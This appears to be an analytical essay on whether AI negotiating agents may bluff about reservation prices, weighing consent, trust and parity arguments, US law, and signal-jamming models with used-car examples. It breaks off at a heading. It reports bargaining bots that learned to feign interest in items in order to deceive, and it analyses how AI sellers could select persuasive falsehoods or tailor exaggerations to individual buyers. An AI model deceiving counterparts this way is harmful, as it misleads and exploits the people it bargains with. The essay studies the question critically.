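# Superior AI persuasion skill as a reason to restrict AI bluffing in negotiation

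## Bluffing in negotiation and why people are allowed to do it

Bluffing in negotiation means giving the other side a false or misleading picture of one's bargaining position to get better terms. For example, a seller might overstate the lowest price she would accept, or a buyer might hint at a cheaper offer that does not exist. Many people who consider themselves honest bluff without guilt, and many writers on business ethics think it is permissible.

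*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* (Kim et al., 2021) describes an early case from 2017, in which Facebook researchers trained programs to bargain in plain language. The programs learned to feign interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later give it up as a show of compromise, though nobody had designed them to do this. Once AI systems bargain on behalf of people and firms, somebody has to decide whether the permission people have to bluff extends to them. One reason to refuse it is that an AI negotiator may be better than a person at making up a false story, fitting it to one listener and keeping it consistent. The strength of that reason depends on what the permission covers and what justifies it among people.

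### Terms and a running example

A party's reservation price is the lowest price it would accept as a seller or the highest it would pay as a buyer. Its outside option is what it will do if there is no deal, such as selling to another buyer. The counterpart is the other party in the negotiation. A principal is someone an agent, human or machine, bargains for.

Suppose the seller of a used car would accept $20,000, the buyer would pay up to $24,000, and neither knows the other's limit. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and their gains always add up to $4,000. At $23,000, for example, the seller gains $3,000 and the buyer $1,000. If the seller says, "I can't go below $21,000," the buyer believes it, and they settle halfway between that false floor and the buyer's ceiling, the price is $22,500 instead of the $22,000 they would have reached using the true floor. The bluff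 moves $500 from the buyer to the seller without increasing their total gain. Had the seller claimed a floor of $25,000 and the buyer believed it, there would have been no sale and the whole $4,000 would have been lost.

A bluff is a false or misleading signal about one's own reservation price, outside option or resolve, made to get better terms. A true statement can be a bluff. For example, a seller may say that two people rang about the car this morning, when both rang to say they had lost interest. Deception here means causing someone to hold a false belief, whether by a false statement or a misleading true one. *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* (Cramton and Dees, 1993) instead defines deception as any deliberate act or omission meant to create or support a false belief, whether or not it succeeds.

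Writers on bluffing define lying differently, and some of their moral disagreement comes from those definitions. For Kim and colleagues, a person lies by asserting something they do not believe to be true. Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021), adds an intent to deceive and to disadvantage the other person. Carson, in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), does not require that intent, but does require that the speaker vouch for the truth of the statement. His example is a house seller who calls $90,000 the absolute minimum but is ready to take $80,000. In Carson's view, nobody in such a setting vouches for the figure, so the seller hasn't lied. In what follows, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. The car seller's sentence is a lie under this definition, which leaves open whether it was wrong.

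Falsely saying "I can't go below $21,000" differs from lying about the goods. Cramton and Dees sort deception by its subject: the thing for sale, future actions such as threats and promises, and "settlement preferences", which include a party's reservation price, time pressure and the weight it puts on each term. The false floor concerns settlement preferences. Saying that a car with a bent frame "has never been in an accident" concerns the goods, and it can leave the buyer worse off than with no deal, because a buyer who would pay $24,000 for a sound car might pay only $15,000 for a crashed one. A false floor costs the buyer part of the gain, but a buyer who stays below their own maximum still gains something.

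The line between a permitted bluff and a lie is blurry, especially when bargainers talk about their outside options. *An unreasonable assumption* (Sherwood, 2025) describes how a buyer can easily slide from "I am not prepared to pay more than £10,000" to "I only have £10,000", which is a claim about a bank balance, while the seller responds by inventing a rival buyer. Carson once saw a seller do this. He and his wife needed a car within a week, and the salesmen could tell. While they were haggling, their salesman crossed the showroom to speak to a colleague. The colleague then dialled a number, and the phone on the salesman's desk rang. The caller was supposedly a "Mr. Smith" offering $3,500 for the car they wanted.

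People do tend to judge bluffs leniently. Sherwood cites a British study with 240 questionnaires in which people rated fifty kinds of consumer misconduct, six of them lies. They rated misstating one's finances while haggling over a new car as less wrong than every other lie except giving a false age to get a beer. They thought it was worse to tell a waiter that good soup tastes funny. In *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, Dees and Cramton (1991) asked why people who condemn deception elsewhere would be so ambivalent about it in negotiation.

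### A game whose players know the rules

The oldest answer in the modern debate comes from a 1968 essay by Albert Carr, which compared business to poker. Carr argued that business has its own rules, that the law sets them, that they do not include the everyday demand for candour, and that anyone who takes part accepts them. Later writers mostly limited the claim to bluffs about reservation prices. Carson also thought poker was the wrong comparison. A poker player bluffs by raising on a weak hand or looking pleased with a bad card, without stating anything, whereas business bluffs are usually statements. He prefers the board game Risk, where players make false statements to each other about their intentions.

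The case for allowing bluffing is weakest in its claim that negotiators consent to it. Knowing that someone may lie to you is different from agreeing to it. In an example Sherwood borrows, a commuter whose route runs through a dangerous neighbourhood has not consented to being mugged. Many people bargain because their job requires it or they need somewhere to live. Bluffing can also harm people outside the negotiation. If a bluff leads a drug company to overpay for a packaging machine, patients may pay more for the drugs.

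Sherwood's second objection is cleverer but, I think, judging by the debate it started, less successful. If negotiators had really agreed that what they say about price may be false, saying so aloud would change nothing. But it would turn the seller's claim into "I can't go below $21,000, though perhaps I can", which tells the buyer nothing. Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, answers with a parlour game called Liar, Liar, whose rules require players to tell lies about their own lives. Everyone consents, yet the lies can still deceive because nobody knows which statements are false. So people can consent to lies without making them pointless. Strudler concedes, however, that there is little sign that negotiators do consent.

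Strudler instead appeals to assumption of risk. A person who knowingly and voluntarily takes a risk has no complaint when it comes true, provided that it was fair to leave the risk with that person. Strudler imagines a puritan who joins a poker game after announcing that he does not consent to any lying. The others laugh and play on, and they do him no wrong. But knowingly taking a risk is not enough if the fairness condition isn't met. When a factory worker knowingly disabled a flimsy safety device, for example, courts have still held the manufacturer responsible for the injury because it hadn't built a better device. In a 2025 reply, Sherwood objects that someone buying a first car or a first home does not take the risk voluntarily, because it is imposed on them. He allows an exception for places like a tourist bazaar, where everyone knows the practice and nobody needs to buy. Under this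 justification, whether the used-car seller may bluff depends on facts about the buyer. A hobbyist buying a second car has plausibly assumed the risk, but someone who needs a car by Monday to keep a job may not have.

### No invitation to trust

Kim and colleagues do without consent. They build on an older idea, which they trace to Charles Fried, Bernard Williams and Strudler's earlier work, that a lie is wrong because it betrays trust the liar has invited. Their definition has three conditions. One person lies to another unethically when

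- the speaker believes that some proposition is not true, or at least does not believe that it is true;
- the speaker asserts the proposition to the listener;
- the assertion breaches a trust, which means that cultural conventions and social expectations made it rational for the listener to think that the speaker was offering an assurance of truthfulness.

If the first two conditions hold and the third fails, the statement is a lie and still not an unethical one.

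The authors apply the definition to two conversations at a car lot. In the first, the dealer says the car can't be had anywhere in the area for less than $25,000 and offers it at $24,500 as a month-end favour. The customer answers that the budget is $20,000. Both are lying about their reservation prices, but neither takes the other at face value. The customer treats the dealer's price as a negotiable opening offer, so there is no trust to breach. In the second conversation, the customer asks about airbags. The dealer replies that the car has six and falsely adds that the firm's own mechanics recently certified them. Convention invites the customer to rely on this answer, so the lie is unethical. The authors add that price lies also pass three more general moral tests: everyone could tell them and still get what they bargain for, both sides foresee them, and they tend to leave both sides better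 off. A lie about safety fails the first two.

Carson's idea of vouching amounts to much the same thing, but he and Kim and colleagues disagree about whether the conventions or the actual listener determine if a bluff is wrong. Kim and colleagues' third condition depends on what it would be rational to believe given the conventions, so a teenager who has never haggled and believes everything a dealer says about his rock-bottom price seems not to have been wronged. Carson thinks it is usually wrong to bluff someone who isn't bluffing back, and wrong in particular to take advantage of an unusually honest or naive partner.

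Conventions also vary by country. Kim and colleagues think a price bluff may be permissible in the United States but not in Scandinavia, where, they say, bargainers may expect full disclosure from the start. There may not yet be a convention for machines. If a dealer's chatbot falsely tells a customer that $63,500 is the lowest price in the dealership, Kim and colleagues decline to call the lie permissible outright, because people might trust a bot on every subject, including price, and a bot gives none of the bodily signals that warn a listener to be careful. They treat the question as a matter for surveys.

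Even between humans, there is a tension in the idea that a bluff is innocent because the listener doesn't rely on it. If listeners gave bluffs no credence at all, sellers would have no reason to bluff. The economist Robert Frank, whom Shell quotes in *When Is It Legal to Lie in Negotiations?* (1991), describes the art of bargaining as largely a matter of sending misleading messages about reservation prices, and presumably some of those messages are believed. Kim and colleagues answer this with discounting, a listener's correction for the exaggeration they expect from a speaker. If buyers expect $1,000 of exaggeration and subtract $1,000, the exaggeration has no effect on them. This justifies bluffing only to the extent that listeners discount accurately.

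### Self-defence and mutual benefit

Carson holds that it is usually permissible to misstate one's position when one has good reason to think the counterpart is doing the same, and usually impermissible otherwise. Because the practice is so common, a bargainer may presume that a counterpart's claims about price are false unless there is special evidence that they are true. This presumption doesn't apply to a counterpart who has made no such claims. A strict reading therefore makes the used-car seller's bluff hard to justify, because the seller gave the false figure of $21,000 before the buyer had said anything about money. A buyer who then falsely claims a budget of $20,000 has a better case.

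Sherwood thinks the principle covers almost nothing, because your lie can deceive and so hurt me only if I don't know that you are lying. Carson anticipated this objection. A trusting person (he counts himself as one) may still half-believe a claim for a few minutes, panic and make a foolish offer, or reveal in his first reaction how badly he wants the deal. Many people who have bought a house will probably recognise this, but it supports only a narrow use of the principle, and Sherwood reports that in 2010 Carson conceded that self-defence seldom justifies lying in negotiations.

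Dees and Cramton offer a looser version, drawn from talking to negotiators, lawyers and students. In their revised wording of 1995, the duty to refrain from a regrettable kind of conduct weakens, and perhaps disappears, when people in that setting have no reasonable grounds for trusting one another to refrain, and when refraining alone would add significant costs or risks. Strudler had objected that such a principle would let a software entrepreneur beat up an untrustworthy rival to get his trade secrets. *Deception and Mutual Trust* (Dees and Cramton, 1995) replies that law and custom have tamed violence and fraud, so the victim of a threat can call the police, while talk about reservation prices is still a frontier. Dees and Cramton consider bluffing "morally regrettable" even where it is justified, because the world would be better with less of it, and they point to no-haggle car dealers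 and published invoice prices as signs that it can become less common.

Strudler took a more favorable view in 1995, arguing that false statements about price help both sides because they let people who can't trust each other communicate indirectly. Kim and colleagues describe the problem that bluffing is supposed to solve. If the car's seller and buyer told each other their limits, the seller would hold out for the buyer's maximum of $24,000, and the buyer would hold out for the seller's minimum of $20,000. The talks would stall, so the parties need to reveal information gradually, through offers, the size of each concession, a show of reluctance or a walk towards the door.

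From this they conclude that a bot that never bluffs can wreck a deal. They imagine a dealer whose real minimum is $32,000 and who says so from the start. The customer takes this for an opening position, says it is well over budget and offers $26,000. The dealer truthfully repeats that $32,000 is the minimum, and the customer goes home disappointed and a little insulted. They say both would have gained if the dealer had lied in the usual way.

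The example is good evidence that a bargainer who starts at the limit will do badly where everyone expects concessions, but it gives no reason to think that the bargainer must say anything false. If the customer's budget was below $32,000, no lie could have produced a sale. If the customer was bluffing about the budget, the dealer needed room to come down, and could have had it by asking $35,000 at the outset. That would not have been a lie, because an asking price is not an assertion about one's minimum.

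Dees and Cramton give another argument against the idea that bluffing benefits both sides. They grant that false statements may pass useful signals and do little harm among sophisticated negotiators who can decode one another, but then the statements hardly deceive. Where they do deceive, the benefit is hard to find. Even skilled people decode badly, as they do with inflated letters of recommendation, and firms sit through costly strikes to prove that they can't pay more. Sherwood gives a numerical example of the danger. A buyer would pay up to 90 per cent of the list price and a seller would accept 75. The seller swears that no discount is possible and the buyer swears that 70 per cent is the limit. If they believe each other, they will see a gap of 30 points where there is an overlap of 15.

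Dees and Cramton also make a point that matters a good deal for AI, though they don't develop it. When both parties are trying to deceive each other, they write, we may not cry too much for the loser, "especially if they are equally skilled".

### The view that these lies are wrong for people too

Sherwood concludes that negotiators have no special permission to lie, so there is none to lose. Lying is wrong unless something weightier overrides it, as when a murderer asks where the victim is hiding, and a lie told in business is no less wrong than the same lie told at home. His test case is Zach, a salesman whose boss would accept almost any price for the first sale of a new machine. Zach tells a regular customer that other buyers are keen and that his boss forbids discounts, then sells the machine an hour later at 20 per cent off. Sherwood considers this a lie told to make a customer pay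 more, though some people would call it normal bargaining.

Sherwood also doesn't think honesty requires negotiators to reveal their limits. They can refuse to discuss "best" or "final" prices, and if they always refuse, a refusal reveals nothing. The car's seller would ask $23,000, decline to say whether that is the lowest figure, and invite an offer. He also cites experiments in which bluffing backfired. In one, 112 students announced whether they meant to enter a market and then chose whether to enter, and those who announced falsely did worse. That game is quite different from haggling over a car, and Sherwood admits that lying can be profitable in one-off sales, such as those of used cars.

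Sherwood's case against universal consent is strong. It is weaker against the trust account, because a convention can remove a statement's usual assurance of truth even if some listeners never agreed to it. Reasonable people can disagree about whether he is right, and the answer makes a large difference to the question about AI. If he is right, an AI agent that misstates its lowest acceptable price does wrong, as does a human who does the same, and greater skill isn't needed to explain why.

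Even if lying in negotiation is wrong for humans too, AI's superior persuasion skill could still matter. Sherwood considers only outright lies, not misleading true statements or silences, though he accepts that these can do as much harm. A very skilled speaker may rarely need to lie, so the dispute about skill would shift to these other ways of misleading. Skill could also affect whose lies do the most harm and which ones deserve attention first. For anyone who thinks humans may bluff, the question of whether superior skill justifies restricting AI bluffing remains fully open.

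### Bluffs in United States law

American law is closer to Carr's view than to Sherwood's. Shell notes in a 1991 article that it imposes no general duty of good faith on people negotiating a commercial agreement. It does forbid fraud, but common-law fraud requires, among other things, that the victim relied on the false statement. Kim and colleagues see this reliance as the legal counterpart of trust. A reasonable customer does not rely on what a car dealer says about the dealer's lowest price, so a false claim about that price does not establish fraud. A customer can reasonably rely on what the dealer says about airbags, so a false answer there can be fraud.

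Lawyers who negotiate for clients have a more explicit rule. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct bars lawyers from telling outsiders anything they know to be false about the law or about a material fact, as the Practising Law Institute's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* explains. Under the official comment, in the version that the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes publishes, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are "ordinarily" not statements of material fact, given "generally accepted conventions in negotiation". A lawyer selling the car for a client could therefore say that the client won't go below $21,000, even if the client would accept less.

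The exemption has limits. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* warns that a specific and verifiable false claim goes beyond permissible posturing, and gives a misstated cost figure as an example. Falsely saying "my client paid $20,500 for it" would therefore not be allowed. The Supreme Court drew a similar line for labour negotiations in a 1956 case that Carson cites. It required honesty in claims that others can check objectively, such as a company's ability to pay higher wages, but exempted statements about intentions. The invented rival bidder falls in between, because it looks like a checkable fact, yet Sherwood reports Shell's count that courts have very seldom found such inventions fraudulent.

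The exemption in Rule 4.1 is useful evidence of the convention, although the rule binds only lawyers and a legal exemption does not settle a moral question. Under the comment, the exemption is based on how people ordinarily take such statements, and whether it applies can depend on the circumstances.

### What the permission assumes about the listener

Each of the grounds for the bluff leans on the person who hears it. Between them they suppose that the listener

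- knows that people exaggerate about price in this sort of deal, and that this particular speaker may be doing it, which a person talking to a machine may have no settled reason to think;
- can discount the claim by roughly the right amount, even under time pressure and even when the speaker is convincing;
- keeps price talk apart from claims about the goods, where trust is still in order;
- is bluffing too, or at least could;
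- can read the signals well enough for both sides to get something out of them, which is where Dees and Cramton's "equally skilled" comes in;
- came to the table by choice and can leave it at a bearable cost.

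## The argument that superior skill removes the permission to bluff

A listener can correct for a bluff only if she can judge roughly how far the speaker is exaggerating. Between two people haggling over a car this usually seems a safe assumption, since most adults have told a few exaggerations and heard many more. It seems less safe if the seller is an AI agent that can make up a better story than any salesman could. The argument that such an agent loses the permission to bluff goes as follows:

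1. People may bluff about their bargaining position only because the counterpart can anticipate the bluff and correct for it.
2. Counterparts can do that only where both sides have roughly equal ability to persuade and to see through persuasion.
3. AI agents are so much better at this than people that the rough equality breaks down.
4. So people cannot reliably anticipate and correct for an AI agent's bluffs.
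5. So the permission to bluff does not extend to AI agents that negotiate with people.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but premise 1 is open to dispute because of the word "only". Strudler, for instance, thinks bluffing is permitted because the buyer knowingly took a risk, and a buyer can do that without being able to correct for the bluff. Someone with his view could accept premises 2 and 3 and still let the AI agent bluff. The argument has more force against people who defend bluffing by saying that listeners discount the exaggeration and end up no worse informed.

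Premise 2 can fail. A tourist with no talent for haggling can do reasonably well against a master rug seller if a friend has told her that opening prices in that market are about three times the real ones. She doesn't need to match the seller's skill if she knows the custom. So premise 2 holds only where skill changes how much speakers exaggerate, or how much listeners believe them, in ways the listener doesn't know about.

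### Rough parity

The idea behind premise 2 comes from Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), which starts from the fact that law and custom tolerate a good deal of mild deception. For example, a lawyer may tell the jury she is confident that her client is innocent, a politician may claim to be confident of winning, and a carmaker may advertise a safety award without mentioning that a rival won one from a more credible organisation.

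Tarsney gives two reasons why the harm from mild deception between people stays manageable. People have come to expect it and adjust for it, and the "rough parity of intellectual and communicative capacities among human beings" limits how much one person can gain from another by subtle means. He points out that it is much easier to get someone's life savings with outright falsehoods than with carefully chosen truths. He thinks AI systems may be able to do more harm than people through mild deception alone, and this is one of his reasons for holding AI-generated content to stricter standards than people.

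The lawyer's professed confidence and the car seller's stated floor are both claims about the speaker's own mind, which nobody else can inspect, and convention warns listeners not to rely on either. So it is reasonable to extend Tarsney's point to bluffing. But Tarsney lists adjustment and parity as separate safeguards, while the numbered argument makes the stronger claim that adjustment depends on parity. The tourist in the rug market adjusts well without parity. Parity could also keep losses small for people who adjust badly, because the person across the table isn't skilled enough to exploit the mistake very far.

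American law contained a version of the parity idea a century earlier. In the Second Circuit's *Vulcan Metals Co., Inc. v. Simmons Mfg. Co* (1918), the buyer agreed to pay $75,000 for a vacuum-cleaner business after hearing the seller praise the machines, which by some accounts were nearly worthless. Judge Learned Hand wrote that there is some talk "no sensible man takes seriously", because neither side usually believes the opinions a seller states, and each knows it. But he thought it made a great difference whether the parties stood "on an equality". He would judge a chemist's false opinion about a compound differently if it were given to a layman rather than to another chemist. Because this buyer had had every chance to test the cleaners, Hand treated the two sides as equals and excused the praise. But he thought a jury should consider a claim that the cleaners had never been on the market.

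Hand was concerned with equal knowledge of the goods. That can't carry over directly to reservation prices, because even an expert buyer can't examine the lowest price a seller would accept. If equality matters there, it has to be equal skill at exaggerating and seeing through exaggeration, which is much harder to observe than whether someone is a chemist. Hand also remarked that sales talk induces "a compliant temper" in buyers by some subtler route than belief. If he was right, a buyer who believes none of it may still become more compliant, and discounting the seller's stated price won't correct for that.

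### Choosing from many possible statements

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests that an AI agent might be able to select effective falsehoods in a way that a person can't. A language system chooses among many coherent things it could say next. If it chooses only by the likelihood of a sale, it will say whatever sells, true or not. Evans and colleagues call the strength of this selection "selection power". The systems of 2021 produced plenty of falsehoods, but most were harmless because they hadn't been selected for their effect on a listener. With more selection power, a system can find falsehoods that are profitable and that people will believe. Evans and colleagues call these AI "lies", whether or not the system believes them to be false.

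A rough calculation shows how much a seller can gain by choosing from more drafts. Suppose the persuasive force of the sentences a seller might use follows a bell curve. A person who thinks of three on the spot and uses the best one will land, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above the typical sentence. A program that drafts a thousand and uses the best will land about 3.2 above it. If the program can't reliably tell which sentence is best, and its guesses have a correlation of only 0.5 with the real effect, its advantage over the typical sentence halves to about 1.6 standard deviations. That is still nearly twice the person's advantage, even assuming the person has perfect judgment.

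A bluff leaves less room for selection than these numbers suggest. In the bare sentence "I can't go below $21,000," the speaker can choose little except the figure. The advantage would have to come from what surrounds the figure, such as the reason given for it, when it comes up, and the answers to the buyer's follow-up questions. None of this has to be false; the car seller's misleading remark about the morning's two callers was true. Evans and colleagues focus on falsehoods because these are easier to check than a statement's effects, while Tarsney wants standards that cover misleading truths as well. The experiments on AI persuasion bear on how much of this advantage AI systems have.

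### Three complaints

If AI agents do have a large advantage, it could undermine the permission to bluff in three ways. The buyer could discount the agent's claims by the wrong amount and end up with a false belief about the floor. The buyer could lose more to each bluff than people were prepared to tolerate from human bluffers. Or the agent could be taking unfair advantage of a weakness that the buyer can't help and can't exploit in the agent. The numbered argument is worded for the complaint about discounting, but people who find it convincing may have either of the others in mind.

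| Complaint | Facts that would support it | Facts that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill defeats discounting | Buyers misjudge how far AI agents exaggerate, and experience doesn't put them right | After hearing an AI seller's claims, buyers still estimate its floor about as well as a human seller's |
| Skill enlarges the loss | Buyers pay noticeably more, or miss more good deals, when an AI agent bluffs than when a person does | The extra loss is small |
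| Skill takes unfair advantage | This particular buyer is much weaker than the agent and could not reasonably have avoided the match | The buyer has an equally capable agent, or chose the contest knowing the odds |

One complaint can apply without another. Someone who misjudges the seller's floor for a $60 lamp and pays $4 too much has discounted badly but lost almost nothing. A fleet manager who buys cars all year with her own AI agent might lose a lot of money to a clever bluff, but she can hardly say the two sides were unfairly matched. A nervous first-time buyer whom an AI agent talks out of $50 may have been treated unfairly even if buyers as a group discount accurately.

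The usual case for holding AI to stricter honesty differs from all three. Evans and colleagues argue mainly that the laws and reputations that restrain human liars restrain software less, that one system could lie to millions of people, and that checking a machine's statements may be easier than checking a person's. These reasons would apply even to an AI agent that bluffed no better than the average car salesman.

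### The discount in numbers

The complaint about discounting needs the most explanation because a standard economic model of discounting, called signal jamming, seems at first to count against it. In this model, a speaker distorts a signal that the listener relies on to judge something hidden, and the listener knows that speakers do this. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* uses the model to defend price bluffs by AI. The version below adapts it to the used car, with numbers invented for illustration.

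The seller's true floor is $20,000, but the seller states a floor *l* dollars higher. Exaggerating has a cost, which might include the effort of inventing a story, the risk of getting caught in a contradiction and damage to the seller's reputation. Let that cost be *k·l²*/2, so that each further dollar of exaggeration adds more to the cost than the one before. Smith's Stanford slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 6*, use the same squared cost for managers who inflate their company's reported earnings.

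The buyer starts from the seller's stated floor and subtracts the exaggeration she expects. She gives the result a weight of *a*, and gives the remaining weight, 1 − *a*, to what she knows from elsewhere. Suppose her other information, perhaps from a price guide, points to $20,000. Every extra dollar of exaggeration then raises her estimate of the floor by *a* dollars. If the seller values each dollar of that rise at a dollar, the seller's net benefit is *a·l* − *k·l²*/2. It is largest when the last dollar of exaggeration costs exactly what it brings in, so that *k·l* = *a*, or

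*l* = *a*/*k*.

With *a* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.0005, the seller exaggerates by $1,000 and says, "I can't go below $21,000." A buyer who expects this subtracts $1,000 and arrives at the true floor. The table shows what happens when an AI agent does the selling and exaggerating becomes half as costly, and then when the buyer also relies more on what the seller says. In each case the buyer still subtracts $1,000, as she would with a person.

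| | *k* | *a* | Stated floor | Buyer's estimate | Buyer's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seller | 0.0005 | 0.5 | $21,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Exaggeration costs half as much | 0.00025 | 0.5 | $22,000 | $20,500 | $500 |
| Buyer also relies more on the claim | 0.00025 | 0.8 | $23,200 | $21,760 | $1,760 |

If the two then settle halfway between what the buyer believes the floor to be and her limit of $24,000, the price is $22,000 in the first case, $22,250 in the second and $22,880 in the third.

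The ordinary seller gains nothing by exaggerating, but it does so because buyers would discount an honest figure too. Smith's slides give the example of company managers. If a manager stopped inflating the figures, investors would go on subtracting as before. Similarly, a car seller who truthfully names $20,000 to a buyer who expects $1,000 of exaggeration leaves her with an estimate of $19,500. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) point out in *Truth and Deception* that a predictable exaggeration can't deceive a rational listener, and that a literal truth can mislead a listener who expects an exaggeration.

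The two changes in the table correspond to two things people mean by persuasive skill, lying more easily and getting the buyer to rely more on the claim, and the second is much more doubtful. An agent that invents stories easily and never contradicts itself plausibly does have a lower *k*. But a sensible buyer would decide how much to rely on a claim by how informative it is about the floor, and a smoother delivery doesn't make it more informative. In one of the models in Smith's slides, where listeners are unsure how much the speaker stands to gain from exaggerating, rational listeners rely on the speaker *less* when exaggerating is easier. So the last row of the table describes a buyer whom the agent has persuaded to trust it more than she should. More than two-thirds of the $1,760 error depends on that misplaced trust. If AI agents can lie easily but can't induce it, the complaint about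 discounting is a good deal weaker.

### Buyers who learn

The obvious objection is that buyers will stop subtracting only $1,000 once they learn that AI sellers exaggerate by $3,200. They will then subtract $3,200 from the stated floor of $23,200 and arrive at $20,000, which removes the error. Kim and colleagues rely on this kind of discounting.

Bertomeu and Cheynel model an extreme case of the objection. Their speaker faces one penalty for departing from the literal truth and another for leaving the listener with a wrong belief. As the first penalty shrinks toward zero while the second stays in place, the speaker's exaggeration grows without limit, yet the listener comes to learn everything the speaker knows. They warn against taking this case literally, and the speaker's total penalty also grows without limit. Still, the case shows that the size of an exaggeration is a poor guide to whether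 it deceives anyone. An AI agent's readiness to exaggerate more than a person would is therefore not enough to support the argument.

There is some evidence that listeners do learn. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for small coding jobs and send a short written proposal with each bid. Before chatbots, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort, and a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250. After AI made tailoring nearly effortless, employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply, and it stopped predicting whether a worker would complete the job successfully.

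The employers protected themselves in a way that hurt workers. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the market without written proposals, employers did slightly better and workers did worse overall. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. The same thing could happen to sellers, although applying for a job isn't haggling and a tailored proposal isn't a lie. If buyers learn to ignore what sellers say about their floors, a seller whose floor really is $23,000 can't convince them of it. Bluffing would then fail to deceive, and it would also stop helping people communicate, which was one of the reasons for allowing it.

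Car buyers are also worse placed to learn than employers who hire every month. Someone who buys a car every eight years gets little practice, and the agent she faces next time will be several generations newer. Tarsney worries more generally that AI is improving so fast that it could do serious harm before people learn to be appropriately sceptical. An AI seller can also make it harder for buyers to learn from one another. As Evans and colleagues point out, a system that talks to each person separately could lie to those who know least about a subject and tell the truth to the rest, so the people best able to notice a falsehood would never hear it. A price guide or consumer website could make up for some of this if the exaggeration was similar enough across buyers for a published figure to be useful.

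### Sellers who look alike

This suggests a better reply to the objection. Suppose buyers learn the average exaggeration, but sellers vary and buyers can't tell them apart. Half exaggerate by $1,000 and half by $3,200, and buyers give their claims a weight of 0.8. (At that weight, a seller stops at $1,000 only if its *k* is 0.0008, meaning that exaggerating costs it more than it cost the ordinary seller in the table.) The best a buyer can do is subtract the average, $2,100. With a seller that exaggerated by $3,200, she subtracts $1,100 too little and overestimates the floor by 0.8 × $1,100, or $880. With the more restrained seller she underestimates it by the same amount, so every estimate is wrong even though her errors average out to zero.

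AI agents are likely to vary in this way. Their principals will give them different instructions, and the five language models that bargained in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) differed clearly in honesty, though hardly at all in the results they got. Differences in skill can confuse listeners even if every speaker stays equally close to the literal truth. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, even an honest account of the facts contains some noise. One interpretation they offer of this noise is that a better salesperson gives a rosier impression of the same facts. If speakers are penalized only for literal untruth, they pass on all of that noise and the listener can't remove it.

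With this reply, the complaint still holds, but in a changed form. Buyers no longer lose money as a group. Under the earlier halfway rule, a buyer pays $440 too much to a seller that exaggerates a lot and $440 too little to one that exaggerates little, which in effect moves money from the second kind of seller to the first. But buyers do miss some good deals. Someone who would pay up to $20,800 for the car and estimates the seller's floor at $20,880 won't buy it, although the seller would have taken $20,000.

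Buyers can reduce the error by relying less on what sellers say. If they halve the weight they give sellers' claims to 0.4, sellers gain less from exaggerating, the two kinds of seller cut their exaggeration to $1,600 and $500, and the error falls from $880 to $220. But buyers also learn less from true claims. A seller whose floor really is $1,000 above what the price guide suggests now raises the buyer's estimate by only $400 instead of $800.

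Real investors seem to behave roughly as this reasoning predicts. Smith's slides describe a model of company reporting, published by Fischer and Verrecchia in 2000, in which investors don't know how strongly a particular manager wants to push up the share price. They subtract the exaggeration they expect on average, and they react less to reports when they are more uncertain about managers' motives. Ferri, Zheng and Zou (2018), in *Uncertainty about managers' reporting objectives and investors' response to earnings reports*, tested this using 2006 rules that made firms disclose how they paid their executives. Once investors could see what managers stood to gain, share prices responded more strongly to earnings reports than at firms the rules did not yet cover, mainly among profitable firms. Investors are professionals with a lot of practice, so someone buying a family car would probably not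 adjust as well.

But all of this evidence is about human speakers, which is a problem for the argument because human car sellers also differ in how much they exaggerate, and buyers can't easily tell them apart. Suppose half of them exaggerate by $500 and half by $1,500, and buyers give their claims a weight of 0.5. Buyers who subtract the average exaggeration are then off by $250 each time, and people have put up with that. The argument therefore works only if AI agents make the variation worse, or harder to detect, than it already is among people. That might well happen while some sellers use strong agents, some use weak ones and some still do their own talking. The problem would be smaller if nearly everyone ended up using a few well-known models that exaggerate about equally.

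It would also matter less if buyers could tell which agent they were facing. Tarsney proposes requiring AI-generated content to identify the exact model and include the prompt that produced it, so that readers could see whether someone had told the model to mislead. In the example, a buyer who knew she was facing the $3,200 kind of agent would make no error. A label would help less if the same agent exaggerated by $500 to one buyer and $5,000 to the next, depending on what it had inferred about each. The complaint about discounting would then depend more on the agent's tailoring of its claims to each buyer than on its general eloquence.

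### How much a bluff can take

People who worry that skill enlarges the loss can grant that buyers are right on average. They can still say that a rule tolerating bluffs made sense when bluffs cost little, but may not if bluffs cost much more. To make this case, they have to say how much is too much. Dollar amounts alone won't settle it, because a human negotiator's bluff in a company merger can move millions, and defenders of bluffing don't usually object to that. The share of the other side's gain that is lost to the bluff seems a better measure. The used-car buyer would have gained $2,000 by paying the true floor. In the last row of the table, she pays $880 more than the floor and loses 44 per cent of that gain.

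This kind of loss is limited, because a false floor can't push a buyer past her own maximum. However persuasive the agent is, a bluff about its floor can cost her at most the $2,000 she would have gained. If the agent gets her to pay $26,000, it must have changed what she thinks the car is worth or how badly she thinks she needs it. Her complaint would then be that the agent lied about the car or manipulated her, and the permission to bluff never covered either.

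The buyer can still miss a good deal if the agent convinces her that the seller's lowest price is above her limit. But a skilled agent has a strong reason to avoid that, since the seller would lose too. An agent that can work out roughly where the buyer's limit lies will stop short of it more reliably than a clumsy human bluffer. Greater skill could therefore mean both fewer failed deals and a larger share for the seller. Whether that is better or worse than human bluffing depends on how much one objects to the seller's larger share, and the argument's supporters would have to object to it strongly.

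Comparing prices could also miss part of the buyer's loss. A buyer who knows that she is up against a strong agent might spend her Saturday checking what similar cars have sold for, or pay for an agent of her own. She may then estimate the floor accurately and pay a fair price, but that price won't include the time or money she spent preparing.

### Unequal opponents

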